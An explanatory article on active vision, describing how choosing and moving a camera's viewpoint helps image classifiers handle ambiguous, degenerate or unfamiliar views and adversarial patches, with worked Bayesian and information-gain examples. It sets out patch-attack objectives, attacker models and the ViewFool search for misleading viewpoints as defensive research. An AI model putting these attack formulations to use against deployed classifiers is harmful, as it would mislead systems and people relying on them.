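# Choosing the camera's viewpoint as a defence against ambiguous and adversarial images

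## What does it mean for a classifier to choose its viewpoint?

Active vision is the area of computer vision and robotics concerned with systems that control their own cameras to get more useful images. A program that has to name an object can move the camera and take another image before answering. Roboticists have worked on the idea for about half a century, mostly for mapping, inspection and grasping. More recently, researchers in machine-learning security have adopted it as a defence against people who alter objects to make image classifiers fail.

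An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For example, given a photograph of a mug with its handle sticking out to the left, a competent classifier whose list includes both "mug" and "tumbler" might return 0.96 for mug and 0.02 for tumbler (all figures here are invented). If someone turns the mug until its body hides the handle, the same classifier may return 0.50 and 0.45.

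A classifier's probabilities depend on the image, and the image depends on where the camera stood. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a scene *x* with a true label *y*. A camera in state *s* obtains an observation *o* of the scene, and the classifier *f* maps *o* to a guess at *y*. The camera's state is its viewpoint, which engineers often describe by yaw (how far round the object the camera stands), pitch (how far above or below it) and distance. A single-frame classifier works from one *o* and has no control over *s*.

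### Where the idea comes from

Tenenbaum wrote perhaps the earliest doctoral dissertation on the subject, about a vision system in which the computer set the camera's parameters as part of recognition. He worked in the Stanford Research Institute team that built the mobile robot SHAKEY between 1966 and 1972. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2017) trace the history from his dissertation onward in *Revisiting active perception*. They also quote an early remark by Barrow and Popplestone that a recognition program might simply walk round an object to resolve an ambiguity. Barrow and Popplestone offered no method for doing so, and other researchers did not pursue the idea.

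The programme took shape in 1988, when Bajcsy (1988) complained in *Active Perception* that most work on machine perception consisted of static analysis of passively sampled data, whereas people adjust their eyes, move their heads and change position to get a better view: "We do not just see, we look." In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) distinguished this sense of "active" from the one engineers use for sensors that emit a signal, such as radar and sonar. An ordinary camera emits nothing, but a system can still use it actively by deliberately changing the camera's settings based on how the system has interpreted the data so far.

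Aloimonos and colleagues, also in 1988, gave a more geometrical definition, in which an observer is active when it controls the geometry of its sensors to improve its perceptual results. They proved that certain problems in recovering shape, depth and motion are ill-posed for a passive observer (the data do not fix a single stable solution) but well-posed for an active one. The proofs do not show that a moving camera helps a neural network tell a mug from a tumbler, so researchers have to test that by experiment.

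Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in their review *Active Visual Perception*, count a system as active only if it chooses its movement at least partly for the visual evidence it expects to gain, and then uses the new image in a later decision. Bajcsy and colleagues exclude any fixed, pre-specified control loop. A delivery robot that happens to film a mug from twenty angles as it drives past is therefore not active, and neither is a camera on a preset circular track. Processing different regions of one stored image is a separate technique, because the camera collects nothing new.

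### Four arrangements

Experiments on viewpoint choice compare four ways of giving a classifier images. In the simplest, the classifier gets one frame and answers. A laboratory can instead mount several fixed cameras, say four equally spaced round a table, and combine their images. At least one camera will probably show the mug's handle, but every object gets the same four views, even when fewer would be enough to identify it.

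In active viewpoint selection, the system uses the views it has already gathered to decide where the camera goes next, whereas in random movement nothing guides the camera from one view to the next. The system keeps a running summary of the views so far, called its belief, and a policy turns that summary into the next movement. If the belief is split between mug and tumbler, a good policy moves the camera to where a handle would be visible if there were one. Systems differ a good deal in how the policy predicts which view will be informative and in how they merge the views into one answer (fusion).

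Among the four, random movement is the control for whether choosing the viewpoint helps. *Grasp Synthesis for Novel Objects Using Heuristic-based and Data-driven Active Vision Methods* (2021), a study of robot grasping, calls it the standard baseline in the active vision literature. The study's random policy picks a direction at each step without constraint, so the camera may move back and forth between its starting pose and a neighbouring one. A random policy that never repeats a position is a stronger baseline. If a chosen sequence beats only a random policy that can repeat positions, its advantage may come from avoiding repeats.

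### Why the comparison has to hold things constant

Suppose an active system, which moves its camera, names 95% of mugs correctly and a single-frame classifier names 80%. The gap could come from the number of views, the way the system combines them, the way it chooses them, or a better network. Li and colleagues therefore ask that a comparison keep the same perception network, first view, permitted movements and sensing budget. If the active system starts with the handle in sight while the baseline starts behind the mug, or can rise above the table while the baseline can only circle it, the result is little evidence of how well the active system chooses its views.

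Designers of active recognition systems often define the task with a limit on the number of views. *Pairwise Decomposition of Image Sequences for Active Multi-View Recognition* (2016), for instance, defines the aim as achieving the highest classification accuracy over a given number of views.

Results from underwater robotics show how much the choice of viewpoint matters. *Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024) tested, in simulation, a vehicle that classifies targets from sonar images. The tests varied how the vehicle picked its views and whether its network used an "angular viewgraph", a representation that relates the views to one another by angle. The logic of the comparison also applies to cameras.

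| How the vehicle picked its views | Accuracy without the viewgraph (average views) | Accuracy with the viewgraph (average views) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, few views | 0.85 (1.18) | 0.92 (1.18) |
| At random, many views | 0.94 (4.59) | 0.97 (4.59) |
| All views | 0.97 (6.00) | 0.99 (6.00) |
| By the learned policy | 0.92 (2.35) | 0.95 (1.18) |

With the viewgraph, and an average of 1.18 views for both the policy and random movement, choosing viewpoints raises accuracy from 0.92 to 0.95. For the same number of random views, adding the viewgraph raises accuracy by seven points, a larger gain that comes from combining views well. Random movement with nearly four times as many views reaches 0.97, which on its own would make choosing look useless. Without the viewgraph, the policy beats a small number of random views by seven points, but it also uses twice as many views, so the whole gain can't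 be credited to choice.

A three-point difference from one simulation, reported without error bars in the table, does not fully support the researchers' description of the choice of the next view as crucial. The stronger case for the policy is that it needs fewer views. It came within two points of the accuracy that random movement reached with 4.59 views, while using about a quarter as many. Where each view uses travel time or battery charge, that saving may matter more than the accuracy.

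### Missing evidence and misread evidence

The view of the mug with its handle hidden is ambiguous because the image contains too little information to separate two classes, and a better network cannot supply what is missing. If mugs and tumblers are equally common and look identical from behind, the best possible classifier will be right half the time on such images. *Next-Best-View Estimation based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Object Classification* (2021) opens with a similar case, in which objects look the same from directly above but can be told apart once the camera moves. Li and colleagues make the general point that a stronger model interprets the available data better but cannot fully make up for evidence that was never collected.

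Now the mug's handle is visible again, but a small printed pattern is stuck to its side. A person still sees a mug with a sticker on it, while the classifier returns "lampshade" with a probability of 0.97. In this adversarial case, the frame shows enough to identify the mug, so a better network could in principle classify it correctly from the same frame.

After an ambiguous view, the network's probabilities are ideally split, which is a signal to look again, and one view of the handle resolves the ambiguity. After an adversarial view, the network may be confidently wrong. A system that moves only when it is unsure would then not move, and a system that does move has to outweigh the false evidence already in its belief. Li and colleagues warn more generally that a system with an inaccurate estimate of its own uncertainty may seek the wrong evidence and reinforce a mistaken belief. Wu and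 colleagues are more hopeful, describing adversarial patches as a cause of abnormally high uncertainty, which further views can reduce. Much of the case for moving the camera depends on how often that holds for a given patch, which has to be tested empirically.

The same mug can present both problems. Moving the camera round to find the handle also takes the patch out of view if the patch is on the opposite side. But if the patch is next to the handle, the view that resolves the ambiguity also shows the patch most fully, and a policy trained only on clean objects would move straight to that view.

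### The attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually while people still read it correctly. An adversarial patch confines the alteration to a printed or rendered pattern on or near the object. Wu and colleagues state the patch-maker's problem as

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(o,p;s)),\,y\big)$$

Here *p* is the patch, and *A* projects it into the image as it appears from camera state *s*. The patch is large and square-on from the front, narrow from the side, and not visible from behind. The loss 𝓛 measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The attacker looks for the single pattern that maximises the average loss over camera states.

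How well an attacker can solve this depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters and can calculate how a small change to each point of the patch would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they don't have the parameters, so they have to learn from the model's outputs or develop the patch on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

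An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. A white-box attack need not be adaptive, because an attacker can know every parameter of the classifier and still prepare a patch as if the camera stood still. Against a moving system, an adaptive attacker also accounts for the policy and the fusion.

Wu and colleagues criticise what they call passive defences on this ground. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, and purification tries to detect and remove the patch from the image. Both work on a single observation and rely on assumptions about the attacker, so an attacker who breaks those assumptions can get through. In a follow-up from the same group, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism and claim that their moving system holds up against adaptive attacks. It is fair to judge a defence by how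 it handles attackers who break its assumptions, and defences that move should be judged the same way.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the wrong answer they wanted. The same experiment can give different figures depending on what one counts. Suppose a classifier names 90 of 100 clean mugs correctly, and a patch makes it misname 45 of those 90. The attack success rate is 50%, excluding the ten mugs the classifier already got wrong. If the attacker wanted "lampshade" and got it 18 times, the targeted success rate is 20%. Accuracy on all 100 patched mugs is 45% if the ten others are still wrong.

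An attacker's access matters as much as their knowledge. Someone who sticks a printed pattern to the mug needs that one pattern to work from every distance and angle the defender may choose for the camera. Someone who has broken into the camera's software or data link can add a new perturbation to each image after capture. Moving the camera round the mug shrinks, distorts or hides a printed patch, but it doesn't weaken a perturbation added after capture, even when the handle is in plain view.

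Camera movement is therefore mainly a defence against people who alter objects. It may also reduce the effect of an attacker inside the data link who can only reuse one stored perturbation, or who cannot calculate a new one fast enough, because the scene changes between frames. But an attacker with access to the mug can wrap the pattern all the way round it, so that it is visible from every viewpoint. Even a single small patch may withstand some movement, because the formula already averages over camera states.

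## Why can a single image mislead a classifier when nobody is attacking it?

A classifier can misname a mug that nobody has tampered with. Sometimes the image doesn't show the handle, the one feature that separates a mug from a tumbler. At other times the handle is visible, but the mug is lying on its side or the camera is pointing straight down into it, and few of the network's training photographs show mugs that way. Another view can help in both cases, but how far the camera has to move and how likely a random move is to work depend on the cause.

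### Views that hide the difference

In occlusion, another object or part of the object itself blocks the camera's view of the feature that matters, as when a mug's body hides its handle. In accidental alignment, nothing blocks the feature, but the camera happens to be where parts of the object coincide in the image. For example, a dinner plate seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin bar. Researchers call such a view degenerate or accidental because it loses structure that almost any neighbouring view would show.

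Kender and Freudenstein (1987), in *What Is a 'Degenerate' View?*, argued that a view is degenerate only with respect to a particular rule for inferring a solid object from its image. Suppose a program assumes that lines which meet in the image also meet in space. If the near edge of a box only appears to touch the far edge of a shelf, the view is degenerate for that program but harmless for one that ignores lines.

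They also pointed out that the definition depends on how sharp the camera is. With an infinitely sharp camera, two edges would merge only if they lined up exactly, which would almost never happen from a randomly chosen viewpoint. In a real image, edges within a pixel or so of each other merge, so they also merge from viewpoints close to the exact alignment.

Dickinson, Wilkes and Tsotsos (1999), in *A computational model of view degeneracy*, estimated how much of the space around an object these zones take up. They modelled a flat-faced object and a perspective camera, and calculated the probability that a random view contains a degeneracy. The probability was about 20% for typical settings of a recognition system and as high as 50% for some others. These are not error rates, because a view can be degenerate in one corner and still show plenty of the object, and a modern network can also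 use colour and texture, which the geometric model leaves out.

*A Computational Model of View Degeneracy and its Application* (Wilkes, Dickinson and Tsotsos, 1997) showed that a system cannot detect degeneracy from a single viewpoint. Nothing in a picture of the mug from behind indicates that the handle is hidden. A classifier trained on many tumblers and few mugs seen from that side may therefore be confidently wrong, just as with an adversarial patch, and the system gets no signal to look again.

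One proposed remedy is to control the camera's focal length. Zooming in separates edges that nearly coincide, but narrows the field of view. Adding a second viewpoint is more direct. If two views were independent and each had a 20% chance of being degenerate, both would be degenerate 4% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, both would be degenerate 25% of the time.

Views a few degrees apart are not independent. A small step is usually enough to break an accidental alignment, but a mug's handle is hidden across a wide arc of viewpoints, so the camera has to move much further to bring it into view. If the distinguishing mark is on the underside of a mug standing on a table, no available viewpoint will show it.

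If the 20% estimate is right, a camera that starts at a good viewpoint also has a one-in-five chance of moving to a degenerate view when it makes a random move. A system that trusted only its latest image would then replace a sound answer with a poor one.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much accidental views impair nine foundation models, which are large networks that other programs reuse for many tasks. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers scored every viewpoint by how much the embedding changed, on average, between that view and its close neighbours, and called the 3% with the largest changes unstable. They then split the unstable views into two clusters by their embeddings. On inspection, one cluster held mostly accidental views and the other mostly views that were rare in training,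 such as an object at an uncommon angle.

The table gives the share of images for which CLIP, a model that matches images to text, ranked the correct label first or among its top five. The test used computer renderings of household products and real videos of everyday objects.

| Type of view | Products, first | Products, first five | Videos, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.23% | 68.74% | 78.58% |
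| Unfamiliar | 22.47% | 42.56% | 68.45% |
| Accidental | 0.84% | 3.00% | 48.36% |

The product categories overlap, so the first-five column is fairer for them. In that column, CLIP loses about a third of its accuracy on unfamiliar views and nearly all of it on accidental views. The gap is smaller on the videos, where the accidental cluster also includes objects that were briefly blocked from view.

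The split between the two types is rough. A human annotator's labels agreed with CLIP's clusters only 69% of the time, the lowest figure among the nine models. But the nine models agreed with one another moderately well on which views were accidental and hardly at all on which were unfamiliar. This makes sense because a plate seen edge-on appears as a thin bar whichever network classifies it, while whether a view is unfamiliar depends on the images the network learned from.

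Michalkiewicz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from one embedding, whether a view was unstable. It was right 82 to 97% of the time on the product renderings and 72 to 77% on the videos. This does not contradict the earlier result that one view cannot reveal a degeneracy, because the classifier learns which kinds of image tend to be unstable. A thin bar is a fair hint of instability, but there is no such hint in an image of a mug with its handle hidden.

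### Views unlike the training photographs

*Ultimate3D* (2026), a study of how well multimodal models understand camera position, describes real photographs as strongly biased towards frontal, eye-level views. A network trained on such photographs has few examples of other views to learn from.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy can fall when objects appear in random poses. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, including a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception-v3 correctly named 83.23% of the renders from 36 common angles per object, slightly better than it does on real ImageNet photographs. When the researchers gave each object random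 rotations and positions within the camera's field of view, median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%.

Part of that drop in accuracy comes from objects that were small in the frame. The random poses varied the object's distance as well as its angle, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close to the camera.

In a second test, the researchers started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. Turning the object to a random new yaw produced an error 69% of the time.

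Inception-v3 was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median top probability of 0.21 against 0.41 when it was right. That is encouraging for a system that looks again when it is unsure, but confidence is not a reliable way to detect errors. Inception-v3 also wrongly assigned images of the 30 objects to 797 different classes with a probability of at least 0.7.

Moving the camera to a common angle would probably correct many of these errors, but the classifier would probably fail again from another random pose. On these figures, the choice of view matters far more than the number of views. However, a robot that keeps objects upright and centred would never encounter most of the poses in the experiment, so the gap should be much smaller in its case.

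In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) ran a similar check with real photographs. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and whether to hold the phone above it, at 45° or to the side. An outline on the phone's screen showed the pose. They collected 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet. People got about 95% right, and the images they consistently got wrong showed either unusual specimens or degenerate viewpoints. A second view would help only with the degenerate viewpoints.

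Barbu and colleagues compared one classifier's accuracy at the best and worst settings of each factor. The gap was 20% for the object's rotation and 15% each for background and viewpoint. The viewpoint figure is probably too high, because they ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging, which counts random differences as part of the gap. With about 160 images per class divided among three viewpoints, chance alone would produce a gap of several points even if viewpoint did not affect the classifier. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) adds that the dataset is itself biased, since it contains only indoor objects that people can easily move.

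### A fraction of a second later

Neither experiment shows what happens along the path of a moving camera. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* by using ordinary video. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 clips and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four human reviewers removed any neighbour that looked different because of fast motion, blur or a changed background, and any pair in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. The remaining pairs were near-duplicates that showed the same distinctive features, so hidden features cannot explain the errors.

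The researchers scored each of 45 classifiers on the chosen frame and on the worst of its neighbouring frames. Median accuracy dropped by 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. The accuracy of a ResNet-152 network trained further on video frames still dropped from 84.8% to 70.2%.

A worst-case score is severe, and it does not measure the chance that any one camera step makes the classifier wrong. Suppose a classifier that is right on the chosen frame has an independent 1% chance of failing on each of 20 neighbouring frames. It would fail on at least one of them in 18% of clips. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which Shankar and colleagues discuss, did not use the worst neighbour and found a loss of only about 3% over the same interval.

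Tiny camera movements sometimes flip a classifier's answer, and a system that acts on each frame separately will act on those flipped answers. The experiment measured only the harm from this instability. The instability also helps if most frames near a bad one are classified correctly, because moving the camera briefly and then taking a vote over several frames would outweigh the occasional error.

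### Searching for the worst viewpoints

Some failures cover a much wider area. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding adversarial viewpoints, which are camera positions from which a classifier misnames an unaltered object. These viewpoints exist whether or not anyone searches for them, so a robot could stop at one by chance.

The method uses about 100 photographs of the object, taken from known positions, to train a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render an image, a program follows a line from the camera through each pixel, samples points along the line and blends their colours according to density. Training adjusts the network until its renders match the photographs. The trained network can then produce realistic images of the object from positions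 that were not photographed.

The search then runs over six numbers: yaw, pitch and roll, and shifts of the camera along three axes. The researchers limit their range so that people can still recognise the object. Rather than look for a single worst position, ViewFool looks for a probability distribution *q* over viewpoints *s*:

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(R(s)),\,y\big) + \lambda\, H(q)$$

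Here *R*(*s*) is the image rendered from viewpoint *s*, and *f*, *y* and 𝓛 mean the same as in the patch-maker's formula. Unlike the patch-maker, which changes the object and averages over camera positions, ViewFool changes the camera positions and leaves the object alone. *H*(*q*) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Without that term the distribution would shrink towards a single point, which is of little use in practice because nobody can place a real camera exactly there and small flaws in the NeRF might be what fooled the classifier.

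At each step, the program draws 50 viewpoints from the current distribution, renders them, runs the classifier and measures the loss. It then shifts the centre and width of the distribution to raise both the average loss and the entropy, and repeats this 100 times. The search uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works as a black-box attack.

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 19.28% of images taken from ordinary positions in the hemisphere above the object. Its error rate rose to 53.98% for viewpoints drawn at random from the full permitted range, which includes tilted and off-centre cameras, and to 88.79% for viewpoints drawn from ViewFool's distribution. At the centre of that distribution, it misclassified 98% of the NeRF renders and 91% of images of the original 3D models.

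The random figure is the relevant one when nobody is steering the camera towards views that mislead the classifier. It also suggests that even an unplanned move out of a bad region has close to an even chance of giving a correct answer, and that returning to an ordinary position has a considerably better chance.

However, the camera has to move far enough. The distributions that ViewFool found had a standard deviation of about 22° in yaw, so a camera that shifted by five degrees would usually still be among the failing viewpoints. Unlike in the video clips, where one frame was misclassified among correct ones, a system that takes several views close together may repeat the same error and become more confident in it.

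The effect also occurs with real objects. The researchers photographed eight of them with a phone, ran the search and filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81 to 100% of the frames for seven objects, including a school bus that it labelled a harmonica. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every angle.

They also turned the synthetic viewpoints into a public test, ImageNet-V, with 100 images of each of the 100 objects, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, a large vision transformer (a design that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles), scored 49.85%. Larger models within a family tended to do better, while training against pixel-level attacks did not help much.

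ImageNet-V tests classifiers on viewpoints chosen because they fooled ResNet-50, so its scores don't measure how often a camera encounters such views. Different networks fail on many of the same viewpoints in this test, so running a second classifier on the same frame is a weak substitute for moving the camera.

### Newer models

All the classifiers in these experiments are old, and some newer models do much better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and at odd angles. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. On the rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, and the best of five networks built purely for vision scored 70.1%. The study also tested general vision-language models, which take both images and text. GPT-4 and Claude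 models from 2024 lost accuracy on rotated objects too, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because those images had fooled another network, EfficientNet, which made the test somewhat unfair to networks. On the rest, the best vision network scored 82% and people were almost perfect.

People needed time to recognise rotated objects. When the image vanished after 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards the networks' level. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, and they never saw the object from a second angle. The single image held enough information to identify the object, and both people and at least one model could extract it. A better network, or training on more viewpoints, can therefore reduce errors from unfamiliar views without moving the camera, but neither can reveal a handle that is hidden from view.

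Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models have become less sensitive to viewpoint but are still affected by it, though these measurements test tasks other than naming an object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well vision models mark out objects as the viewpoint moves further from their reference images. DINOv3, one of the newest models, was generally the strongest, but at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. Weaker models got steadily worse as the viewpoint moved away from the reference images.

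*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models could judge from an image how far a task had progressed. Most vision-language models did substantially worse when the image came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration. Prompting for explicit reasoning improved even GPT-5's results across viewpoints only modestly, and strong models often did worse with it when the viewpoint stayed the same.

Models also remain biased towards frontal views. *Ultimate3D* tested whether models could tell which way the object in a real photograph was facing. Those without special training answered "Front" to most questions, even though the correct answers were balanced across the options. Further training on synthetic images raised accuracy by 15.2 points on average, with the largest gains on rear and oblique views.

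A system built on vision-language models cannot rely on extra pictures alone to correct its errors. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested open and proprietary models on several views of one scene and found that they struggled to match objects between views, reconcile complementary evidence and detect inconsistencies. If the camera moves round the mug and photographs the handle, the model still has to match that handle to the object it has just called a tumbler.

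## How does a system decide where to look next and combine the views?

A system that moves its camera to identify an object repeats a loop. It takes an image, updates its belief about the object, scores the viewpoints it could move to, and either moves to the best one or stops and answers. *Active Detection and Localization of Textureless Objects in Cluttered Environments* (2016), a robotics study, describes the loop as repeated action, observation and state estimation. Because the object stays still, the system starts each round with the belief it held at the end of the previous one.

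### Updating the belief

Suppose a robot has to decide whether the object on a table is a mug or a bowl. Its first image was ambiguous, so its belief *b* stands at 50% for each. When the camera takes an observation *o* from viewpoint *s*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each class *y*:

$$b_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{P(o\mid y,s)\,b(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(o\mid y',s)\,b(y')}$$

The likelihood, *P*(*o* | *y*, *s*), is the probability of getting observation *o* from viewpoint *s* if the object belongs to class *y*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

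There are far too many possible images to give each one a likelihood, so Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues (2013), in *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection*, used the output of an object detector as the observation. They simulated a depth camera at 128 viewpoints around each object, ran the detector 20 times at each one, and counted how often each output occurred. They repeated this with parts of the object blocked from view, then turned the counts into a table of likelihoods. Their hypotheses covered the object's orientation as well as its class, because a robot cannot tell which viewpoint will show a mug's handle without some idea of which way the mug is facing.

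To keep the mug example small, let the observation be whether a detector reports a handle, and leave orientation aside. From the side, the detector reports one with probability 0.9 for a mug and 0.05 for a bowl. If the camera moves there and the detector reports a handle, the belief in "mug" becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.05\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.475}\approx0.947$$

### Scoring a candidate view

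The system has to choose a viewpoint before it knows what the detector will report. The usual approach is to measure how uncertain the belief is now and predict how uncertain it will be after each candidate view. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H(b)=-\sum_{y}b(y)\log_2 b(y)$$

With two classes, entropy is 1 bit at 50% each and zero when the system is certain. The expected information gain of a viewpoint is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the observation, with each possible observation weighted by its probability:

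$$G(s)=H(b)-\sum_{o}P(o\mid s)\,H(b_{o,s}),\qquad P(o\mid s)=\sum_{y}P(o\mid y,s)\,b(y)$$

Here *b* with the subscripts *o* and *s* is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after observation *o* from viewpoint *s*.

The robot can move to the side or tilt the camera slightly. After the tilt, the detector would report a handle with probability 0.3 for a mug and 0.05 for a bowl.

| Step in the calculation | Side view | Slight tilt |
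|---|---|---|
| Probability that the detector reports a handle | (0.9 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475 | (0.3 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.175 |
| Belief in "mug" after "handle" | 0.947 | 0.857 |
| Entropy after "handle" | 0.297 | 0.592 |
| Belief in "mug" after "no handle" | 0.05 / 0.525 = 0.095 | 0.35 / 0.825 = 0.424 |
| Entropy after "no handle" | 0.454 | 0.983 |
| Average entropy afterwards | 0.475 × 0.297 + 0.525 × 0.454 ≈ 0.38 | 0.175 × 0.592 + 0.825 × 0.983 ≈ 0.915 |
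| Expected information gain | 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits | 1 − 0.915 = 0.085 bits |

The side view is much more useful for telling a mug from a bowl. After the tilt, the detector will probably report no handle, but this is only weak evidence of a bowl because the detector would miss a mug's handle 70% of the time from that angle. If it reports no handle from the side, that is strong evidence of a bowl.

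The side view may also take longer to reach. Atanasov and colleagues tested a common rule that divides the expected gain by the effort of moving and taking the view. By that rule, the robot should still choose the side view unless it takes more than about seven times as much effort as the tilt.

The sum is easy with two possible observations, but a real sensor can return a vast number. *Active Visuo-Tactile Interactive Robotic Perception for Accurate Object Pose Estimation* (2022) calls the exact calculation intractable. Its robot instead traces rays through its current model of the scene to predict what the camera would measure, then scores the view on that prediction. A similar shortcut for the mug would score the side view only on its most likely result, "no handle", which gives 0.55 bits instead of 0.62. *Deep Active Object Recognition by Joint Label and Action Prediction* (2015) describes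 another system that avoids the calculation by picking views where observations of different objects vary most.

The prediction also fails if something blocks the view. The basic estimate in *Recovering 6D Object Pose and Predicting Next-Best-View in the Crowd* (2015) assumes the object is clearly visible from the candidate viewpoint, so the system builds a 3D map of the scene as the camera moves and uses it to adjust the estimate when other objects are in the way.

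### What the expected gain does and does not guarantee

If the likelihoods are correct, the expected gain is never negative, but a particular view can still increase uncertainty. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is looking at a mug, an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the side view has an expected gain of 0.24 bits. If the detector reports no handle from the side, the belief in "mug" drops to 49% and the entropy rises to almost 1 bit. That is the right response to surprising evidence, and a system that treated every rise in entropy as a failed move would discard useful information.

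The guarantee also depends on accurate likelihoods. Suppose someone paints a realistic handle on every bowl, so that the detector reports a handle 90% of the time for mugs and bowls alike. The side view now carries no information about which is which. A robot using the old likelihood table still predicts a gain of 0.62 bits, moves to the side, and becomes 95% sure of "mug" whenever the detector reports a handle. If mugs and bowls are equally common, it is wrong half of those times. Its entropy still falls as much as it would for a real handle, because entropy measures only how confident the robot is.

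Li and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted value of each view with the improvement the system actually gets from it. In this example, the comparison would reveal the problem only if the researchers measured improvement by accuracy on objects whose class they knew, because the robot's own entropy would show nothing wrong.

### Planning one move or several

A greedy system picks the next view with the highest score, moves there, and repeats. This can fail when a useful view is more than one move away. For example, if a large box stands between the camera and the mug's handle, one step to the left may show only more of the box, while a second step would bring the handle into view. A greedy system gives the first step a score near zero and may never take it.

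Greedy choice is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible result if views have diminishing returns, meaning that a view never adds more after other views than before them. Atanasov and colleagues note that their problem lacks this property, and that a greedy strategy can then do arbitrarily worse than the best one.

Planning several moves ahead takes a lot of computation because the system has to consider what it might see after each move and how it would respond. With 42 viewpoints and two possible observations at each, there are nearly 600,000 three-move sequences of views and observations. Planners therefore use approximations. Atanasov and colleagues' planner works from a sample of the beliefs that the system could reach. Li and colleagues describe another common method, in which the system plans a few moves ahead, makes only the first, and plans again after seeing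 the new image.

Atanasov and colleagues compared these approaches in 70 simulated tabletop scenes, with 50 starting positions in each. The system had to decide whether the object in the middle was a particular bottle and, if so, which of six ways it was facing. It lost 75 points for each wrong answer and 1 point for each view, with a further penalty for moving the camera. The random walk never revisited a viewpoint, which made it a fairly strong baseline. In the table, the figures for scenes with the bottle are averages over its six orientations.

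| How the system chose views | Correct with bottle (average views) | Correct without bottle (average views) | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single view | 54% (1.0) | 90% (1.0) | 31.52 |
| Random walk | 70% (2.4) | 92% (5.0) | 24.82 |
| Greedy | 79% (2.4) | 95% (5.3) | 19.29 |
| Planned | 83% (2.4) | 93% (2.1) | 15.91 |

When the bottle was present, the three moving systems took the same number of views on average, so the differences in their results mostly reflect how they chose views. Greedy choice scored about nine points higher than random movement, and planning added another four. The 16-point gain from a single view to a random walk is not due to the extra views alone, because the single-view system used the detector's output directly, while the others also used the likelihood table. These figures all come from one kind of bottle and a simulated camera.

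Planning helps less when the value of a view changes smoothly from place to place. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, simulated a robot that had to decide whether the doors and signs its detector reported were real. In a scene with one real sign, their planner, which looked five moves ahead, found the sign no more often than a greedy system. But it travelled 20 metres on average instead of 35, because it took the movement required into account.

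A result from a related task also suggests that looking one step ahead brings most of the benefit. In *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision*, Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to move a camera until it could answer a question, such as whether a mug was empty. In the training scenes, they rendered the view after every possible movement and scored how well the model could answer from it. The model learned to predict those scores, so it needed no rendering in new scenes.

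The test covered 377 searches in unfamiliar scenes, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The same vision-language model scored 2.14 when it steered the camera directly, 2.98 after training on one-step predictions and 3.05 after training on two-step ones. A system that could render the real future views scored 2.98 with one step and 3.19 with two, so the trained model got only part of the possible gain from the second step.

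### Deciding when to stop

A system can take a fixed number of views of every object, which makes experiments easy to compare but wastes views on easy objects. It can also stop when the probability it assigns to one class passes a threshold. Atanasov and colleagues set that threshold at 60% for the random and greedy systems. This is low for their scoring, since an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected penalty of 30 points, while another view adds a penalty of 1 point plus a travel penalty.

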